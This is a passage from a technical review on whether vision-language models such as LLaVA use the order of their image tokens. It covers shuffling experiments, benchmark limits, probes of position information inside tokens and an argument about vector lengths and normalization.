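One explanation is that each image token contains information about its own location, so the language model ignores sequence order because it doesn't need it. Shuffled tokens would then be like dropped pages whose numbers still show where each one belongs. Qi and colleagues suggest something similar for a modified LLaVA that also receives vectors from CLIP's middle layers. They think these vectors contain enough spatial detail to make the language model less dependent on its position code. If so, the same could be true to a lesser degree of the original model.

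### Language priors and undemanding benchmarks

One explanation is that LLaVA answers many questions from language priors. Many questions have a likely answer that anyone could give without the picture, such as the colour of a banana or whether the sky is above the sea, and a language model with seven billion parameters has learned many such regularities from text. An answer that doesn't depend on the picture shouldn't depend on the order of the visual tokens either. So if most of LLaVA's correct answers come from the wording of the questions, shuffling can't lower its score much, even if it uses token order when it relies on the picture.

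Lee and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced the figures in MathVista with artificial pictures that lacked the original numerical details. LLaVA-1.5 still solved almost as many problems. Language priors are a less plausible explanation for POPE, where half the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no". A model that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent, while LLaVA-1.5 scores about 87 percent whether or not its image tokens are shuffled.

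The third explanation is that the benchmarks contain few questions that depend on an image's layout. Questions about which objects are present, what colour they are or what someone is doing require the picture but not its layout. If most questions are of this kind, shuffling would barely lower the average score even of a model that relied heavily on token order, because it would spoil few answers.

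Qi and colleagues raise this possibility after a second experiment, in which they retrained LLaVA-1.5 with 256, 64, 16 and then one visual token per picture by averaging the vectors after the projector. On GQA, CV-Bench 2D and POPE the largest drop was 8.5 percent, even though a single token has no order. They give two connected explanations. The model may rely on what the objects are instead of on spatial detail, or the benchmarks may not test spatial detail well.

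The one-token model can't use token order, but it may still have some layout information. An average of 576 vectors could preserve a blurred version of whatever CLIP encoded about position, and retraining gave the model a chance to learn to use it. The experiment is better evidence about the benchmarks. Few of their questions can require much spatial detail, because a model can score nearly as well with one vector per picture.

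### How the explanations combine

These explanations don't exclude one another. Suppose that a share $s$ of the questions in a benchmark requires the picture's layout. The model answers a fraction $a$ of them correctly in raster order and a fraction $a'$ after shuffling. If shuffling leaves all other answers alone, the loss in the total score is

$$L = s\,(a - a') .$$

A small loss can come from a small $s$ or from a small difference between $a$ and $a'$. The difference is small if the model was already guessing with the tokens in raster order, or if it still answers well after they are shuffled. Each set of invented numbers below gives a two-point loss on a benchmark of two-option questions.

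| Situation | Questions that need layout | Correct in raster order | Correct after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few questions need layout | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| The model has almost no layout information in either order | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| Each token contains most of its position | 50% | 74% | 70% |

Language priors reduce $s$, because a model can answer a question about layout without the picture if the wording is enough to infer the answer. In a single benchmark, a model might answer 40 percent of the questions from the wording and 50 percent from the objects in the picture, and need the layout for only the remaining 10 percent, so the dispute is about how large each share is. The two readings of the bag-of-tokens claim can also both be partly true, since a token might indicate that its patch came from the left half of the picture without indicating the exact column.

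Other measurements can distinguish between the explanations. For each explanation, the table lists the results we would expect if it accounted for nearly all of the effect. The last column refers to a model trained with a new random token order for every image.

| Explanation | Score without the image | Questions that need layout | Trained with random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout is lost to the model | Falls sharply | Near guessing in either order | Little change |
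| Each token contains its position | Falls sharply | Well above guessing in either order | Little change, even on spatial questions |
| Language priors | Hardly falls | Near guessing in either order, if the wording gives no hint | Little change |
| Benchmarks need little layout | Falls sharply | Well above guessing in raster order, much worse after shuffling | Little change on general benchmarks, a clear loss on spatial questions |

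The blind baseline, the score without the image, tests only the language-prior explanation. The other three explanations all imply that the image matters. Telling them apart requires spatial questions whose answers can't be guessed, scored with the image tokens both in their original order and shuffled.

Retraining is informative only if the token order varies from picture to picture. A model retrained on tokens ordered by column instead of by row could learn the new order just as it had learned the old one, so all four rows of the table would predict roughly the same scores. With a random order for every picture, the model would have nothing to learn from the sequence. The closest existing experiment, in *Pts3D-LLM*, suggests that order can still be useful when the tokens themselves contain position information, at least for a model that had already learned from ordinary video.

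The newer models' scores also rule out a simple bag-of-tokens claim about the whole LLaVA family. LLaVA-NeXT lost almost half of its ChartQA score when its image tokens were shuffled, which could not have happened if its language model made no use of token order on any kind of question.

### Shuffled words

The earlier dispute about language concerned BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words. Unlike Vicuna, they have no causal mask, so without position embeddings they would treat text as an unordered bag of words. Their developers usually trained them first on a large body of text and then fine-tuned them on each task. Many of these tasks came from GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding.

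In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller related model, ALBERT, on GLUE tasks, then shuffled the words of one sentence in each test example. For six tasks with two possible answers, they kept only examples that the models had answered correctly before shuffling, with equal numbers of each answer, so accuracy started at 100 percent and guessing would have lowered it to 50. On five of these tasks, it fell only to between 76 and 89 percent. This method counts individual changed answers, which neither LLaVA shuffling study did.

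The exception was CoLA, in which the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical. Accuracy fell to 51 percent because the models labelled most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable, which was sensible because shuffling had made them ungrammatical. So sensitivity to word order could vary greatly between tasks, even for the same kind of model.

Pham and colleagues also looked for the cues the models relied on. In movie reviews, a sentence was always positive when its most important word was positive, such as "thrilling", and was negative 94 percent of the time when that word was negative. For a task that pairs questions with passages, they identified 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads that matched similar words in the two texts, wherever the words appeared. Switching off these heads lowered accuracy from 100 to about 76 percent, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.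 In *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, Hessel and Schofield (2021) found that shuffling the input lowered performance on the same task by only 4 percent.

In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They made 100 word-shuffled versions of each sentence pair. RoBERTa correctly labeled at least one shuffled version for 98.7 percent of the examples in one dataset, although it correctly labeled only 90.6 percent of the original pairs.

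The 98.7 percent is less impressive than it looks, because a model that guessed at random among three labels 100 times would almost certainly be right at least once. The paper responds by showing that the models' output probabilities were far from uniform. It also compares the models with a hypothetical one that treats shuffled sentences exactly like the originals. Such a model would never correctly label a shuffled example if it had mislabeled the original. The real models sometimes did, so they didn't ignore word order completely, though they came close.

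### What survived the shuffling

These experiments shuffled the test sentences. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) went further and shuffled the words in every sentence used in RoBERTa's first training stage, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary sentences. Averaged across the tasks scored by accuracy, the model was only 3.3 points worse than one that had learned from normal text. On PAWS, a test of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, it scored 89.7 percent, compared with 94.5 for the other model.

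Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations: the tasks may not require word order, or the model may learn what it needs during fine-tuning. When they also shuffled the fine-tuning sentences, accuracy hardly fell on two tasks but fell noticeably on the others, so both explanations were partly right.

A model that learned from normal text but had no position embeddings scored 57.2 percent on PAWS, far below the model that learned from shuffled text. If the order of the shuffled words was meaningless, it is hard to explain why position embeddings helped so much.

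Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that some of the original word order had survived the shuffling. They trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using the model's vectors for those words. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4 percent of the time for ordinary RoBERTa, 71.8 percent for the version trained on shuffled text and 50.2 percent for the version without position embeddings.

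Part of the reason was that RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before this split. If "bookshop" became "book" and "shop", the two pieces would still be side by side in the right order. The model could therefore learn from shuffled text that adjacent positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

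Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on text shuffled after the split, and the models still showed a faint trace of order. The researchers suspected this was because short and long sentences tend to contain different words, which gives a model some information about position. When they trained a model on words drawn at random from the whole corpus, the trace disappeared. It returned when they drew the words for short and long sentences from different distributions.

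They also tested Sinha's models on harder tasks. COPA has questions about causes and effects, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in ReCoRD the model fills a gap in a text about a news article. In WSC and WinoGrande, the model works out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him."

| Task | Normal text | Shuffled text | No position embeddings |
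|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ReCoRD | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WSC | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

(The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for ReCoRD, which has an F1 score that gives credit for partly correct answers.)

WinoGrande offers two options per question, so guessing gets 50 percent. Training on shuffled text removed more than half of the model's margin above that. The designers of WinoGrande and ReCoRD had filtered out questions that a model could solve from word associations, and Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that such filtering forces models to rely at least partly on word order. The small losses on GLUE were therefore due partly to the choice of tasks and partly to order information that the shuffling left in the text.

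Both points apply to LLaVA, the second more strongly. When Pham and colleagues shuffled a test sentence, they moved the words before the model added its position embeddings, so a moved word carried no information about its original position. Patch shuffling is the equivalent for images. Token shuffling happens only after CLIP has added its position embeddings and processed the patches together, so information about the original positions has a much more obvious way to remain in the tokens.

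A model can also infer order from content alone. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that random word order lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but the loss was small or absent when a language model first inferred the most likely order from the words. Sinha and colleagues had already objected that the most likely order is not always the actual one. For example, "dog bites man" is much more likely than "man bites dog", though both use the same words. Similarly, a model can infer that the sky in a picture is above the grass, but it can't tell from the objects alone whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate.

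Later experiments made models more sensitive to word order by changing their training. Pham and colleagues first taught RoBERTa to recognize sentences with two swapped words. It then became about 1.5 to 2 times as sensitive to shuffling on the GLUE tasks, and its normal scores rose slightly on most of them. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, trained models to label shuffled sentences as invalid, and sensitivity also increased significantly. The earlier insensitivity was therefore not a fixed property of the architecture. However, *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) again found only slight differences between models trained on normal and shuffled text when it tested them on word analogies. It lists the same three possible reasons (undemanding tasks, models that rely little on order, and shuffling that leaves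 essential order information intact) and notes that none has been widely validated.

### Bags of words and patches in vision

A similar problem appeared in models that match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, which represents a picture and a caption as one vector each and compares the two. These models are usually tested on retrieval, which means picking the right caption for a picture from a large collection, or the right picture for a caption. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) found in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that such models could do well on standard retrieval tests even when the caption words or picture patches were out of order.

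They then built a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases in which the wrong caption rearranges the words of the right one, so that a horse eating grass becomes grass eating a horse. The models often failed to prefer the right caption. Yuksekgonul and colleagues traced this to training as well as testing. A model usually learns to tell a picture's caption from those of unrelated pictures, and it can nearly always do this from the objects mentioned. When the researchers added captions with rearranged words to the training as wrong answers, the model became much more sensitive to word order.

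*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) later narrowed the problem to the comparison between picture and text. The picture vector and the text vector each still contain information about which property belongs to which object, but CLIP behaves like a bag-of-words model when it compares them. A low score alone therefore does not show whether a model lacks this information or fails to use it.

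The CLIP result doesn't apply directly to LLaVA, although LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's vision encoder. For retrieval, CLIP compresses the whole picture into one vector and compares it with a caption. LLaVA passes a separate vector for each of the 576 patches to its language model, which can combine them in far more complicated ways than a single comparison.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built an image classifier whose design prevents it from using the overall layout of a picture. Their BagNet, a variant of the standard classifier ResNet-50, detects small local features and classifies the picture by which features occur, regardless of where they are. With features of 33 by 33 pixels, the right label was among its five best guesses for 87.6 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand categories.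 Random guessing would achieve 0.5 percent. Even with features of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet matched AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012.

This is strong evidence about ImageNet, because BagNet's score shows how accurately its images can be classified from local content alone. It is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers, which, unlike BagNet, might use layout. Brendel and Bethge nevertheless suggest that deep networks had improved on older bag-of-features methods mostly through better tuning rather than a different way of classifying images. Qi's one-token version of LLaVA is the nearest equivalent to BagNet, but its averaged vector may still contain some position information.

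Later tests on other kinds of pictures gave less uniform results. Lee and colleagues note that earlier work on ImageNet had found vision transformers, the type of encoder that CLIP uses, to be very tolerant of patch shuffling. But when they shuffled patches for LLaVA-OneVision, its scores were sensitive to the change on MathVista and AI2D, which contain charts and diagrams. They attribute the difference to the structure of these pictures, because moving the patches destroys the numerical content. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT lost little on MathVista when the patches were shuffled, but they had solved only 25 and 32 percent of its problems with the pictures intact.

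## Does shuffling remove the image's layout?

Whether shuffling removes the image's layout depends on how much position information the vision encoder put into each token. The evidence suggests that tokens keep at least rough information about where their patches were in the image. However, the most detailed experiments used other models, and it is less certain how much of this information LLaVA-1.5 can use.

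### How position gets into a token

Each layer of CLIP adds its output to the vector it receives, so the position embedding added to a patch at the input stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. SigLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, also adds learned position embeddings at the input.

Attention also adds information about position. A patch of tablecloth beside a cup can attend to the cup, and its vector then contains some information about what is next to it. A finished token can therefore encode its place in the grid and some information about its surroundings, and shuffling the finished tokens doesn't change either.

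*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) measures how much an image classifier, ViT-B, relies on the part of each patch's vector that encodes position. The experimenters swapped this part between patches just before the second layer. The classifier labelled 80.84 percent of 5,000 pictures correctly when each patch received the position part of the patch at the same location in another picture, but only 56.04 percent when it received that of a different patch in the same picture. The position part must therefore be much the same in every picture, and the classifier needs it. But the experiment didn't test CLIP, and swapping at the second layer doesn't show how much position information is left at the last.

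Some newer encoders add no position embedding at all. The encoder in Qwen2.5-VL uses only rotary embeddings, which change how strongly two patches attend to each other but don't add anything to the vectors themselves. A blank picture makes the difference clear. If every patch is the same white, every patch has the same value $v$, and the attention step gives

$$o_t = \sum_s \alpha_{ts}\, v = v \sum_s \alpha_{ts} = v$$

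for every patch, whatever the weights are. All the tokens come out identical, and none of them contains its position. With CLIP, the same blank picture gives $Ex + p_m$, which differs from patch to patch. A rotary encoder can only put position into a token through differences in what the picture shows. For example, a patch of wall to the left of a lamp gives the lamp a different weight from a patch to its right.

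In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put an extra picture after the question, let its tokens attend to the original picture and the question, and tested how well the model could answer from the extra tokens alone. In Qwen2.5-VL, plain white or yellow pictures were almost useless, while random noise raised accuracy by 21 to 33 points. Plain pictures worked well in Gemma-3-12B and two MiniCPM models. The paper suggests this may be because those models' encoders add position embeddings.

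LLaVA-NeXT uses CLIP, but its tokens contain less information about position than those of LLaVA-1.5 because it splits a large picture into tiles and encodes each one separately. The top left patch of every tile gets the same position embedding, and the order of the sequence indicates which tile a token came from. After shuffling, the language model can only infer the tile from the content. LLaVA-NeXT also receives a small overview of the whole picture, which should be enough to locate large objects but not the small print in a chart. Shuffling therefore probably removes more of the layout from LLaVA-NeXT than from LLaVA-1.5.

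### Recovering positions from the tokens

Researchers often test whether a vector contains some piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that receives only that vector. A linear probe computes scores $\hat y = Wh + b$ from the vector $h$ and picks the option with the highest score.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes on each layer of LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with the tokens in their normal order. The probes learned to predict each visual token's row and column from 50,000 images and were tested on another 10,000. Position was easy to decode from the early layers of the vision encoder, but the signal had largely vanished by the last ones. After the projector, position signals were still strong at the four corners of the image.

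Inside the language model, the probes' accuracy started low, rose quickly and peaked around layer 12 in the smaller model and layer 13 in the larger one. The paper's explanation is that the corners are enough for the language model to infer roughly where each row ends in the sequence. If so, the language model gets much of its detailed position information from raster order, and shuffling would remove that part.

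These are the most direct measurements on LLaVA, and they count against the idea that every token contains its exact position. But tokens could still contain their rough position. Random guessing among 24 columns is correct 4.2 percent of the time. If a token indicated only whether its patch came from the left or right half of the picture, a probe could predict the exact column 8.3 percent of the time. That low accuracy would suggest the token held almost no information about position, yet knowing the correct half would be enough to answer many questions about left and right.

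A linear probe can also miss information that a more powerful classifier finds. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) trained classifiers to assign shuffled tokens from the image encoder ViT-B/16 to their original places among 196 patches. A linear probe was almost perfect on tokens from the early layers but much weaker on those from the deep layers, while a small transformer stayed accurate throughout. One likely reason is that a transformer can compare the tokens with one another, while a linear probe processes each token separately.

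Neither of these encoders is CLIP. *DRAG* (2025) uses a position classifier to reorder shuffled tokens from the twelfth layer of CLIP-ViT-B/16, a smaller CLIP model than the one LLaVA uses. The paper cites earlier work in which a classifier could infer tokens' original positions.

Shuffling the tokens thus doesn't necessarily destroy an image's layout, because a network trained to do so can put many of them back in order. Vicuna had no such training. It received the tokens in raster order, so it had little need to work out their positions from their contents. It may therefore be unable to use position information that a specially trained classifier can recover.

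### Swapping positions inside the tokens

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the position information in visual tokens. They studied Qwen2-VL (2B and 7B), Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B. They did not test any LLaVA models or put the tokens in random order.

Most of the pictures show three equal objects in a row or a column, such as a red, a green and a blue square. The model has to name the colour of the square on one side of the middle one. The main results come from Qwen2-VL-7B.

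The first experiment tested whether the model keeps track of the order of the objects. Cui and colleagues ran the model on two pictures with different colours, and asked about a different direction in each. They then copied the internal vector of the last question token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Copying it in layers 0 to 19 did not change the answer. In layers 20 to 22, the copy made the model name the colour in the first picture at the position the second question asked about. From layer 23 on, the model gave the answer from the second run. The model therefore seems to determine which position the question is about before it looks up the colour there.

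Next, Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the visual tokens just after the projector. The probes learned to distinguish the three positions using the object tokens in 90 pictures, and were almost perfectly accurate on 30 new pictures. They also labelled empty background tokens near each object with that object's position. The predictions formed strips across the picture, such as a vertical strip through the left square.

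The strips appear at different depths in the two types of encoder. The table compares Gemma-3, whose SigLIP encoder adds position embeddings, with Qwen2-VL-7B, whose encoder uses only rotary position embeddings. It shows how often the probe identified an object's position correctly, and the probability the probe assigned to that position for background tokens in the same column and for tokens elsewhere.

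| Encoder layer | Gemma-3: objects | Same column | Elsewhere | Qwen2-VL: objects | Same column | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 29% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 91% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.23 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.25 |

In Gemma-3, the strips are present before any patch has attended to another, so at that point they can only reflect each patch's own coordinates. In Qwen2-VL, position can initially be predicted no better than chance, and attention builds up the position information over the first five to ten layers.

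A square's coordinates alone do not show whether it is the leftmost of three. To test whether the tokens also encode order, Cui and colleagues shifted the whole row of squares left or right, so that the same spot held the last square in one arrangement and the first in the other. A probe trained on both arrangements still identified the squares' order with at least 99 percent accuracy at the tenth encoder layer of both models. A probe trained on only one arrangement mostly failed on the other, which suggests that it had relied on fixed coordinates. The tokens therefore contain both coordinates and relative order, and the encoder computes both before the tokens are shuffled.

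The swapping experiment tested whether the answers depend on this information. Suppose the first picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the second shows them in reverse. The strip with the red square, from the right side of the second picture, goes into the left slots of the first picture's sequence. The strip with the blue square, from the left side of the second picture, goes into the right slots. Red is still in the left slots and blue in the right ones, but the encoder has encoded red as being on the right and blue on the left.

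When asked the color of the square to the left of the green one, the model changed its answer from red to blue. The new answer matched the position encoded in the tokens, even though the order of the sequence still put red on the left. Swapping only the squares' tokens, without the strips of background around them, did not reliably change the answer.

This experiment is closely related to token shuffling because the second picture's left and right strips are swapped in the sequence, yet the model still answers correctly for that picture. The swap is much milder than a random shuffle, since each strip stays in one piece. But it shows that a language model can answer a question about left and right from the contents of the tokens, even when their order suggests the opposite answer.

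However, the swap did not change Gemma-3's answer for objects in a column. In Qwen3-VL, it had an effect only from layer 1 of the language model onward, because this model also feeds intermediate vectors from the encoder into the language model's early layers.

### Removing and amplifying the signal

Cui and colleagues also removed the encoder's information about the order of the objects. They replaced each object's tokens with tokens from a picture of that object alone in the middle, and the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this change. Guessing would give 33 percent.

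| Model | Squares | Shapes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 → 60 | 100 → 62 | 100 → 43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 → 62 | 100 → 51 | 96 → 19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 → 57 | 99 → 64 | 99 → 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 55 → 41 | 55 → 78 | 63 → 42 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, accuracy fell by at least 35 points in every test. It stayed above chance except for Qwen2-VL-2B on everyday objects. Cui and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to a weaker signal that the language model itself builds in its middle layers.

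Pixtral does not fit the pattern. Swapping strips changed its answers only when done in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, and had no effect in the projected tokens or the first seven layers. Cui and colleagues conclude that Pixtral's language model works out the order of the objects with little help from the encoder. This may explain why Pixtral was so inaccurate to begin with, and why its score on shapes rose after the removal. If LLaVA-1.5 worked like Pixtral, shuffling its tokens would remove most of the layout it could use, so we can't assume that the results for Qwen and Gemma also apply to it.

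The last experiment used 440 questions about photographs, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. A question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with the options in both orders. Cui and colleagues added the directions that their probes had learned to every visual token:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha_i w_i ,$$

where $h_t$ is the visual token, $w_i$ is the direction for position $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the strength. This corrected 40 percent of Gemma-3's wrong answers and 54 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while random directions corrected 10 and 13 percent.

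These figures are upper limits because they use the best strength for each question. With one strength for all questions, the shares fall to 27 and 43 percent. When the experimenters chose the strength using some wrong answers and tested it on others, 18 of 52 answers became correct for Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 9 for random directions, and 15 of 62 became correct for Gemma-3, compared with 7.

Amplification can also make correct answers wrong. When Cui and colleagues reran all 440 questions at a single amplification strength, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0 to 70.9 percent, but Gemma-3's rose only from 52.7 to 53.6 percent.

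It is also unclear what the amplification does. Every token receives the same addition, so the addition can't indicate where anything is. It presumably makes the language model give more weight to position information that the tokens already contain. The effect isn't specific to one axis, since a direction learned from left and right also corrected 33 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors about above and below, almost as many as one learned from vertical examples (35 percent). The swapping experiment is much stronger evidence that the language model uses position information inside the token.

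Related evidence comes from another group's paper, *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026), which describes "spatial IDs" that carry location from the image patches to the text tokens. The paper also finds a similar signal for time in LLaVA-Video, and changing that signal affected the model's beliefs about when something happened.

Of the models Cui and colleagues tested, Gemma-3 is probably the most similar to LLaVA-1.5, because its encoder also adds learned position embeddings. But LLaVA-1.5's training updated only the projector and the language model, so CLIP was never trained to supply layout to a language model. The probes on LLaVA also found much less position information after the projector than those on Qwen and Gemma, although the LLaVA probes had to predict the exact row and column, which is harder.

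LLaVA-1.5's scores on 2DS, the benchmark of coloured shapes, are consistent with the image tokens containing their rough positions. With the tokens in raster order, the model did fairly well on questions about a place in the image and badly on questions about the position of one shape relative to another. If it answers the first type using position information inside the tokens, it should still do fairly well on them after the tokens are shuffled. Scoring the two types separately after shuffling would be easy and more informative than another average over a general benchmark.

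### A cup and a plate

Suppose a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, and the question is which side of the plate the cup is on. In CLIP's grid, one patch of the cup might be in row 6, column 6, and one patch of the plate in row 6, column 19. Their numbers in raster order are $24 \times 5 + 6 = 126$ and $24 \times 5 + 19 = 139$.

Token shuffling reorders the image tokens after CLIP has encoded the unaltered photograph. CLIP encodes the cup in column 6 and the plate in column 19. Suppose the shuffle then moves the cup's token to slot 501, which normally belongs to row 21, column 21, and the plate's token to slot 40, which normally belongs to row 2, column 16. A language model that relied on the slots would place the cup to the right of the plate, while one that relied on the tokens' contents would still place it to the left.

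Patch shuffling rearranges the photograph before CLIP encodes it. Suppose the experimenter cuts the photograph into quarters and swaps the left quarters with the right ones. The cup moves to column 18 and the plate to column 7, so CLIP gives them the position embeddings for their new places.

| Change | Column by slot | Column inside the token | Answer by slot | Answer by token contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
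| None | cup 6, plate 19 | cup 6, plate 19 | left | left |
| Token shuffling | cup 21, plate 16 | cup 6, plate 19 | right | left |
| Patch shuffling | cup 18, plate 7 | cup 18, plate 7 | right | right |

After patch shuffling, every source of position information indicates that the cup is on the right. "Right" is correct for the rearranged picture, but a benchmark would mark it wrong because its answer key describes the original. A model that understood layout perfectly would therefore lose points. If the four quarters are put in random order, the cup ends up in the left half and the plate in the right half a third of the time, the reverse happens a third of the time, and both end up in the same half a third of the time.

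A real cup covers many patches, and shuffling scatters their tokens over the whole sequence. The average slots of the cup and the plate would therefore both fall near the middle column. A model that relied only on slots would be close to guessing, rather than reliably wrong as in the table.

With a grid of 14 pieces to a side, patch shuffling also cuts the cup into fragments. The model may then fail a left-or-right question because it can't recognize the cup, so a lower score after fine patch shuffling is hard to interpret. If the score doesn't change, either the questions didn't require much of the original layout or the model was guessing from the start.

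### Scores after patch shuffling

When Lee and colleagues shuffled patches on MMVP, MM-Vet, MathVista and AI2D, LLaVA-NeXT's score on MathVista fell only slightly. This was surprising because token shuffling, which leaves the picture intact and reorders its tokens, lowered the score by 10.3 points, although patch shuffling destroys more of the layout. Missing layout alone can't explain this difference. One possible reason is that patch shuffling still gives the language model a sequence in the familiar order, while a random token order is unlike anything in its training. Part of the loss after token shuffling could then come from the unfamiliar input, and the loss would overstate how much the questions depend on layout.

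Tests of the encoder alone help separate damage to recognition from damage to layout. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) tested how often CLIP chose the right label for 2,000 pictures from Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects and animals. Accuracy was 89.65 percent with intact pictures and 78.60 percent with shuffled pieces 64 pixels wide. It fell to 61.40 percent with 32-pixel pieces and 33.90 percent with 16-pixel pieces. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so the smallest pieces form a 14-by-14 grid, like the finest grid in Lee's experiments.

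With 102 possible labels, guessing would be right about 1 percent of the time. CLIP stayed far above that even with the finest shuffling, but it lost more than 60 percent of its original accuracy on a task with no questions about position.

In *SDCD*, Xia, Wang and Li (2026) shuffled image patches and tested ViT-B/16 on 500 ImageNet pictures and CLIP-ViT-L/14 on matching pictures with captions. Both models still did surprisingly well. The paper concludes that such encoders have largely become bags of visual words that recognize objects by local texture. The Caltech101 result suggests that this conclusion is too strong for CLIP, at least when the pieces are small.

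Some of the damage from shuffling may come from the sharp artificial edges it creates where unrelated pieces meet, rather than from the new arrangement. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) controls for this by drawing the edges of a shuffled picture onto the intact original. For a standard ResNet-50 and a 2×2 grid, the score was 0.950 with the edges alone and 0.921 with the pieces shuffled, so the edges could account for much of the loss when the pieces are this large.

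Xia and colleagues also shuffled the patches of 1,000 pictures and asked a vision-language model whether a particular object was in each picture, the type of question used in POPE. When the object was present, shuffling sharply reduced support for "yes", bringing it close to support for "no". When the object was absent, shuffling increased support for "yes" until, on average, it exceeded support for "no".

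Token shuffling hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's POPE score. We would expect a much larger loss if it damaged the image as badly as patch shuffling does. This is only weak evidence that the layout survives, because CLIP encodes whole objects before the tokens are shuffled but only fragments after the patches are shuffled. The tokens could therefore preserve what the objects are without preserving where they are, and POPE doesn't test location.

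## Does the language model use the order of the tokens?

LLaVA-1.5's language model could use the order of the visual tokens even if each token already contains its rough position. Qi and colleagues argue that it makes little use of the order because the visual tokens are very long vectors. They measured the vector lengths (L2 norms) of tokens from 5,000 pictures and captions, just before the tokens entered the language model. The lengths were between about 10 and 1,000 for visual tokens and between about 0.3 and 1 for text tokens.

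### The vector-length argument

One can write the attention score between a text token with query $q$ and a visual token with key $k$ as

$$A = \frac{\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\phi}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two vectors after RoPE has rotated both. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A visual token is much longer than a text token, so its key is much longer too.
2. Longer keys produce larger scores, so the visual tokens would take almost all of the attention.
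3. A model that attended almost only to the picture couldn't write coherent text. During training it therefore learns to scale these scores down, and the visual tokens end up with very little attention.
4. RoPE works only through attention, so the positions of tokens that get little attention have little effect.

Qi and colleagues cite earlier measurements as evidence that the visual tokens get little attention. In those measurements, the visual tokens got at most a fifth of the attention in most layers.

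Other researchers have confirmed the difference in length. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens have an average length of 39.96 after the projector, while its text tokens average 1.08. *LatentLens* (2026) tested nine combinations of three language models and three vision encoders. The visual tokens were longer than the text tokens in all nine, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

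Long visual tokens don't prevent a model from answering spatial questions. In Qwen2.5-VL, Li and colleagues measured an average length of 56.88 for visual tokens and 0.86 for text tokens, an even larger ratio than in LLaVA-1.5. Yet the version with seven billion parameters answers about 90 percent of the left-right questions in CV-Bench correctly, so long tokens don't explain poor spatial answers in general. Token order may still play only a weak role, because the model may be using position information from its encoder.

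### Normalization before attention

The claim that long tokens have long keys conflicts with the way Vicuna computes them. Before each attention step, Vicuna applies RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\|x\|^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g .$$

Here $D$ is the number of entries (4,096 in Vicuna-7B), $g$ is a learned vector that rescales each entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Before the multiplication by $g$, a visual token of length 40 and a text token of length 1.08 are both rescaled to a length of about 64, the square root of 4,096. With a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, the rescaled text token is less than 2 percent shorter than the visual one. Making a visual token ten times longer would therefore hardly change its key in the first layer.

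Qi and colleagues mention that Vicuna uses RMS normalization, but their derivation assumes that queries and keys grow in proportion to the incoming vectors. In their analysis of long visual tokens, Li and colleagues assume instead that normalization makes the size of a layer's output independent of the length of its input vectors.

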